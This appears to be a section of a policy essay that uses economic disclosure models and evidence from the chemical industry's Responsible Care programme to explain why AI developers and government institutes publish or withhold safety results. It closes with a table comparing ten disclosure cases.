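Developers as a group would also be better off if nobody published. Disclosure changes how the audience ranks them, but their average value is 50 either way, before subtracting what they lose by disclosing. If disclosing takes 10 points from a developer's value, four in five developers disclose, and the average loss across all developers is 8 points. Smith draws the same conclusion for companies in general, but adds that other people may benefit when the loss comes from revealing secrets. For example, if a developer reveals a better way to detect jailbreaks, its rivals and the public both gain.

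How much publishing can hurt a developer depends heavily on what it publishes. A framework reveals few secrets, and most of the Seoul signatories wrote one. Detailed evidence about what is speeding up a company's research could help every competitor, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence of this kind that METR found informative. Very good results may be especially risky to share. Smith describes a model by Wagenhofer in which outsiders are more likely to take an action that harms a company when its news is good, so the company may disclose only moderate results.

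Imprecise tests also make it easier for developers to withhold results. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson 2001) summarizes a finding by Verrecchia that withholding information hurts a company more when the information is more precise, which lowers the threshold for disclosure. Many AI safety tests are imprecise, so a developer gains less by publishing a good result and loses less by withholding a bad one.

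A good company may choose not to publish even when publishing is free. Hotz and Xiao (2006) found that more information can make customers more sensitive to price, which forces competing companies to charge less. This has probably been a minor reason for AI developers to hold back so far, but it could matter more if customers came to see several developers as equally safe.

### When nobody knows whether a result exists

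In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) tried to explain why managers withhold information whose release would not affect future earnings, such as earnings forecasts. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one of them.

Suppose there are 200 developers, of which 100 have tested their models and 100 have not. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, and publishing is free. The untested developers have nothing to publish, and their average quality is 50. Among the tested developers, those below some threshold T also stay silent. There are T of them, with an average of T/2, so the average of all the silent developers is:

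(100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T)

A tested developer exactly at the threshold gets the same value whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal T. Multiplying out gives:

5,000 + T²/2 = 100T + T²

T² + 200T = 10,000

T = √20,000 − 100, or about 41.4

If half of developers are untested, tested developers with scores below about 41 stay silent and pass for untested. A silent developer with a score of 5 is then overvalued at 41, and an untested developer of average quality is undervalued at the same figure. Some tested developers stay silent even when few developers are untested. By the same calculation, the threshold is 24 if a tenth of developers have no result, and 9 if only one in a hundred has none.

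Bad results are also easier to hide when tests can be inconclusive. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the example of a seller whose test sometimes fails to give an answer. The seller announces a good result but says nothing about a bad one, and buyers can't tell whether the silence means a bad result or an inconclusive test.

This problem is common in AI. The Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial in the 2026 reports on the flagship models it assessed. The developers may have run none, or they may have run some and disliked the results. Similarly, a company that has found no incidents and one that has kept quiet about them both publish nothing. But Dye's explanation can't account for a missing framework, since any developer can write one. Smith makes the same distinction for companies in general, arguing that when managers clearly have the information, the cost of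 disclosing it more likely explains their silence.

The likely remedy also depends on which of the two models applies. If developers stay silent because disclosure has drawbacks, a government can reduce them by allowing redactions or by receiving sensitive details in confidence. If nobody knows which tests took place, a public list of tests would help even without the results, because a developer on the list could no longer stay silent and be taken for one that had not been tested.

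### Where these assumptions fit AI badly

The most doubtful assumption is that the audience can verify what a company discloses. Grossman limited his argument to statements that anyone can check afterwards at no cost, such as the number of oranges in a box. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" is too vague. Many safety claims are closer to the doctor's. For example, when OpenAI commits to reduce a risk "sufficiently" before release, readers have no way to measure whether it has done so.

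If the audience can't check a claim, a careless developer can publish the same reassuring sentence as a careful one. The careful developer then gains little by publishing, and other developers don't have to follow to avoid looking worse. Outside testers such as METR can partly solve this problem by checking claims, which may be why a developer with good results would accept the considerable burden of giving them access. Developers with poor results have a reason to refuse, since testers could expose them.

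Milgrom's argument also requires that the buyer know when the salesman is holding something back. He acknowledged that this amounts to the buyer being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a model report can't verify such a statement, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't either until they had sampled the message board and found how much was missing.

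Long reports create another problem. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the data and found that the salesman reports the most favorable items. If a developer has run 20 tests and readers have time for five, it will highlight the best five. A sensible reader should assume that the other 15 results are no better than the worst of the five. Journalists who summarize a 200-page system card on the day of release are in a similar position, though the developer has made the other results available to specialists.

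People also disagree about which results are good. A high score on a dangerous cyber test is bad news for a regulator but may be good news for a customer who wants a capable model. This may help explain why developers publish alarming results about their models' capabilities more readily than results about how well their safeguards work. The people who might suffer from a failure are often not customers. Services Australia, for example, did not choose OpenAI's agent and could not have rewarded a safer developer by buying its product instead.

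According to Smith, managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. The simple models instead predict that managers will rarely volunteer bad news, because the models assume that managers care only about how the audience values the company today. OpenAI's disclosure that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become less effective fits the reputation motive. The fear of lawsuits is more complicated in AI, because California's attorney general has used OpenAI's own public statements against it.

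### Other reasons to publish

Companies may disclose to head off stricter regulation. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) describes a theory by Dawson and Segerson in which enough companies comply with a voluntary programme to keep it credible, even though others do nothing. Those that comply accept the cost because they would lose more if the programme failed and a law replaced it. The White House pledges fit this motive well. The companies promised in 2023 to act until regulation arrived, and President Trump chose the 2026 accord over a statute.

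Publishing safety work to avoid regulation can backfire. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it cited the safety frameworks that major developers had already published, which had shown legislators what they could reasonably require. A company that wanted to avoid regulation might have done better to keep its framework vague, as several did.

A company may also disclose because it expects a law and wants to be ready. From outside, this can look like an attempt to prevent the law. Once the law passes, though, a company that wanted to prevent it has less reason to keep publishing, while one that was preparing for it should publish more and follow the law's format. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Meta published a more detailed framework in April, when SB 53 was already in force, but the four leading developers had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause.

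Shared pledges encourage disclosure by reducing what a developer loses by publishing first. Suppose half of the 10-point loss in the earlier example comes from rivals who learn something and reveal nothing in return. If all of them publish, the loss falls to 5 points and the threshold from 20 to 10, so half of the silent developers disclose. Soon after Dario Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators, Sam Altman did too, which is consistent with this. But a pledge reduces the loss only if companies expect their rivals to keep it, and it doesn't reduce the risk of publishing information that would help an attacker.

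Public scoring shows which companies have not disclosed their safety work. METR could simply count which companies had met the Seoul deadline, and companies assessed for the Foundation Model Transparency Index supplied more information after they saw their draft scores. Scores also influence what companies disclose, because a company that wants to do well on a checklist will answer the questions on it, whether or not they are the most important ones.

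Staff and customers plausibly press developers to publish too, but this is harder to observe because most of it happens in private. Developers compete hard for employees, who know about problems that outsiders don't. Large customers can ask for documents before they sign a contract. None of the ten cases compared below is a clear example of a developer publishing a safety result because staff or customers demanded it.

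Companies also publish when they expect that someone else will otherwise do so first, as OpenAI probably did after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was much slower to publish in the Medicare case, which nobody else knew about.

### What governments gain and risk

Government institutes publish partly because they compete for budgets and influence, and a detailed report on a famous model shows that they can do difficult technical work. The UK had a similar motive in 2023, when it published companies' safety policies just before hosting the first AI summit. Releasing them gave ministers a concrete result before negotiations began.

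Government institutes hold back mainly because they risk losing access to models. No law requires a developer to give the UK's AISI an unreleased model, so an institute that embarrasses a company may get the next model later or not at all. This risk works like the fixed cost of disclosure in Verrecchia's model, so an institute should publish only findings important enough to justify it. It should also publish more freely about models that anyone can download.

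CAISI's reports on Chinese models fit that prediction, though a national interest in criticizing those models would explain the reports equally well. AISI's embarrassing report on GPT-6 Astra is evidence against a strong version of the theory. AISI may risk less by publishing such a report than a small nonprofit would, because OpenAI also benefits from good relations with the British government.

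Dye's model applies to governments too. Institutes don't publish complete lists of the models they have tested, so when an institute says nothing about a model, readers can't tell whether it found nothing, found something serious or never had access. By staying silent, the institute avoids a dispute with the developer and spares it bad publicity.

### Evidence from the chemical industry

The best evidence on voluntary pledges without penalties comes from Responsible Care, a programme that American chemical companies started in October 1989. Earlier in the decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most Americans did not distinguish one company from another. Nash, who has studied such programmes, found that trade associations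 impose environmental codes in industries that citizens and governments distrust. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that the whole industry often suffers when companies fail to regulate themselves. AI developers face a similar problem, since an attack by one company's agents can make people suspicious of every developer.

The industry's trade association required its members to adopt more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets and assessed itself once a year, without an outside check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s, the association had expelled nobody for failing to comply.

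In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used the emissions reports that US factories must file by law, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. To compare plants as different as a small paint factory and a large fertilizer plant, they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and measured each plant's emissions against the level its size and type of production would predict.

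Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as were companies that polluted more than others in their sector. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report great progress even if the programme had caused none of it.

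Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found two weaknesses in that study. Companies that expected trouble reducing pollution may have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was, and the more careful analysis depended on a few companies that joined or left. They studied 1,523 companies with 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated each company's likelihood of joining partly from conditions at its other plants. For example, political pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join, but should not directly change emissions at its plant in Louisiana.

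They also found no average reduction in pollution from membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, was 7% to 9% higher than that of comparable non-members. Pollution across all plants typically fell by 6% a year, so joining offset roughly a year's decline. Two studies using different methods therefore found that the programme did not make members cleaner during its first decade, before it required outside certification.

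The Seoul commitments share Responsible Care's main weaknesses: companies set their own thresholds, largely judge their own compliance and face no penalty. The chemical studies therefore give outsiders fairly strong grounds for not assuming that a company with a framework is safer than one without. But Responsible Care's members reported to their own association, whereas the Seoul signatories promised a public document. The studies therefore offer little evidence on whether a pledge can get companies to publish something, though the Seoul pledge probably did.

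Frontier AI also has far fewer companies than the chemical industry, which makes it more like nuclear power. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". METR and AISI are informed outsiders, but neither can fine an AI company. California's attorney general can, but has struggled to get the information.

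Nobody can yet repeat the chemical studies for AI. Those studies relied on a law that made every large factory report the same emissions data, whether or not its owner had joined the programme. AI has no comparable data for members and non-members, and California's yearly incident reports will not provide it because the state must anonymize them.

Restaurant hygiene cards show what a comparable system would need. A public inspector grades each restaurant by a common method and requires the owner to display the result where customers decide whether to eat, so they don't have to interpret silence or trust the owner's description. A card like this would be difficult for AI because experts don't agree on how to turn safety tests into a grade, and a model can change much faster than a kitchen after the inspection. But the design could work for simpler facts, such as whether an outsider tested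 the model before release and for how many days.

### The cases compared

The table lists each case with the reason that best explains it. "No" in the last column means the evidence isn't enough to tell that reason apart from another.

| Case | Best explanation | Can the evidence rule out the main alternative? |
|---|---|---|
| UK questionnaire, 2023 | A refusal by a named company would have been obvious | Partly. Companies may have hoped to head off regulation, but Meta answered here and skipped the G7 scheme |
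| G7 reporting scheme | A wish to please the home government, at low cost | Partly. The Japanese and French reports fit this, but the large American developers had also promised to take part |
| Seoul frameworks | A shared pledge with a deadline | No. METR's public list and the prospect of EU rules could have had the same effect |
| Model reports | A reputation for openness, and legal duties from 2026 | No. The reports also advertise what a model can do |
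| Outside testers invited by developers | A need for claims that others will believe | No. Inviting testers could also head off a law that requires them |
| Reports by government institutes | A wish to show competence, limited by the need for access | No. CAISI's reports on Chinese models also fit a national interest in criticizing them |
| Hugging Face attack | The victim already had evidence | Yes, for OpenAI's quick admission |
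| Medicare breach | Little outside pressure, hence the delay | No. OpenAI says it was still establishing the facts |
| White House pledges | Heading off regulation | No. The 2026 signatories also had reputations to repair after the summer's incidents |
| State and EU laws | Legal duty | Yes for the minimum that a law requires, no for anything a developer publishes beyond it |
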